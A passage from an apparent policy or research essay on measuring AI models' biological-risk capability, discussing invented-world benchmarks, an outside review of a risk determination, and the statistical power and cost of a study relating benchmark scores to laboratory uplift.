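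*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but criticizes this dependence on possibly fewer than ten experts. It also questions the RNA test, in which the people had two to three hours and the model had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. It calls for new automated tests, more experts and independent checks.

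Invented worlds could supply some of those automated tests. Unsatz already measures whether a model can think of the right structure for an unfamiliar system, and SciResearch-Eval measures whether a model's stated confidence is justified. Both abilities are close to weaknesses that Anthropic named. Testers could measure these abilities hundreds of times instead of relying on three opinions. Neither test would show whether a model has good strategic judgement about a real project.

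Invented-world tests could also help compare models across companies and countries. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They value benchmarks because no other evaluations can easily be compared numerically across companies and over time, but note that models quickly reach the top scores. When that happens, a generator of invented worlds could produce harder ones. NTI notes that different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. Evaluators in rival countries could share an invented world more easily than a test about real pathogens.

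### A study that would measure predictive validity

To find out how much weight to give a score, researchers would need to compare many models' invented-world scores with what the same models help people achieve in a laboratory. The laboratory tasks would have to be harmless stand-ins for hazardous ones, as in the existing trials.

Each model would first attempt a large set of invented worlds several times, using the same software and a generous text limit. The researchers would also measure its general capability with unrelated tests, such as coding and mathematics. The main result would be the partial correlation between the invented-world score and the laboratory outcome, controlling for general capability.

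Measuring the laboratory outcome is the expensive part. A study in which 20 novices worked with each of 30 models would need 600 people, about four times as many as the Active Site trial, and would cost about $7.5 million at the same cost per person. Even then, if half of a model's users succeeded, the margin of error on that success rate would be about 22 percentage points.

A cheaper version could have the same few technicians, or an automated laboratory, carry out each model's instructions exactly as written, including any mistakes. The technicians shouldn't know which model wrote the instructions. Researchers could measure yield or purity instead of counting successes, which gives more information per attempt. This version would test the quality of a model's advice but not its ability to deal with a confused user, so a small trial with novices would still be useful.

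The researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see any laboratory results. The test can be scored in many ways, such as by accurate predictions, exact equations or the quality of explanations, and there are several reasonable ways to measure laboratory success. Anyone who tried every combination would probably find a strong correlation by chance. The plan should name one score, one outcome and one capability index, and state what result would count as failure.

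### Why 30 models are hard to find

A standard approximation gives the number of independent models needed to detect a partial correlation r after adjusting for one other variable:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 4, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. Dividing 2.80 by 0.549 and squaring gives 26, so the study needs about 30 models.

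Huang and colleagues tested 14 models. A study of that size would have about a 41% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 if the models were independent. But the models come from only seven families, and a study with one model per family would have about a 16% chance.

Noise in the laboratory results further increases the number of models the study needs. If only 60% of the variation in those results reflected real differences between models, a true partial correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.39 at most, and the study would need about 50 models.

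Few organizations can supply independent models, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that even models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways. Researchers could include several models from each company and correct for the resemblance, but they may then need many more models. Suppose each company supplied four models, and models from the same company correlated at 0.7 on both measures after adjusting for general capability. The study would then need about 74 models from 19 companies to provide as much information as 30 independent ones.

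Including older and smaller models would increase the number of models tested, but the weakest might fail every laboratory task and so reveal little about what separates the stronger ones. Some companies have withdrawn their older models. Other companies would have to provide versions without safety filters, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

SecureBio suggests learning from fewer models by looking for "correlates of uplift" in the records of laboratory trials. The idea is analogous to "correlates of protection", the easily measured immune responses that help vaccine researchers predict whether a vaccine will work. If one model warned participants about a common mistake and another did not, researchers could check whether a computer-based test of that procedure shows the same difference. A few good trials could then support a much cheaper system for monitoring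 new models.

Matching test failures to participants' mistakes would be harder with invented worlds than with biology exams, because a made-up ecosystem has no counterpart to the procedure a participant got wrong. Researchers could match broader failures, such as sticking to a wrong explanation or ignoring a faulty instrument. They would need to do this across many worlds, since GPT-6's result on an altered law barely predicted its result on the real data for the same problem.
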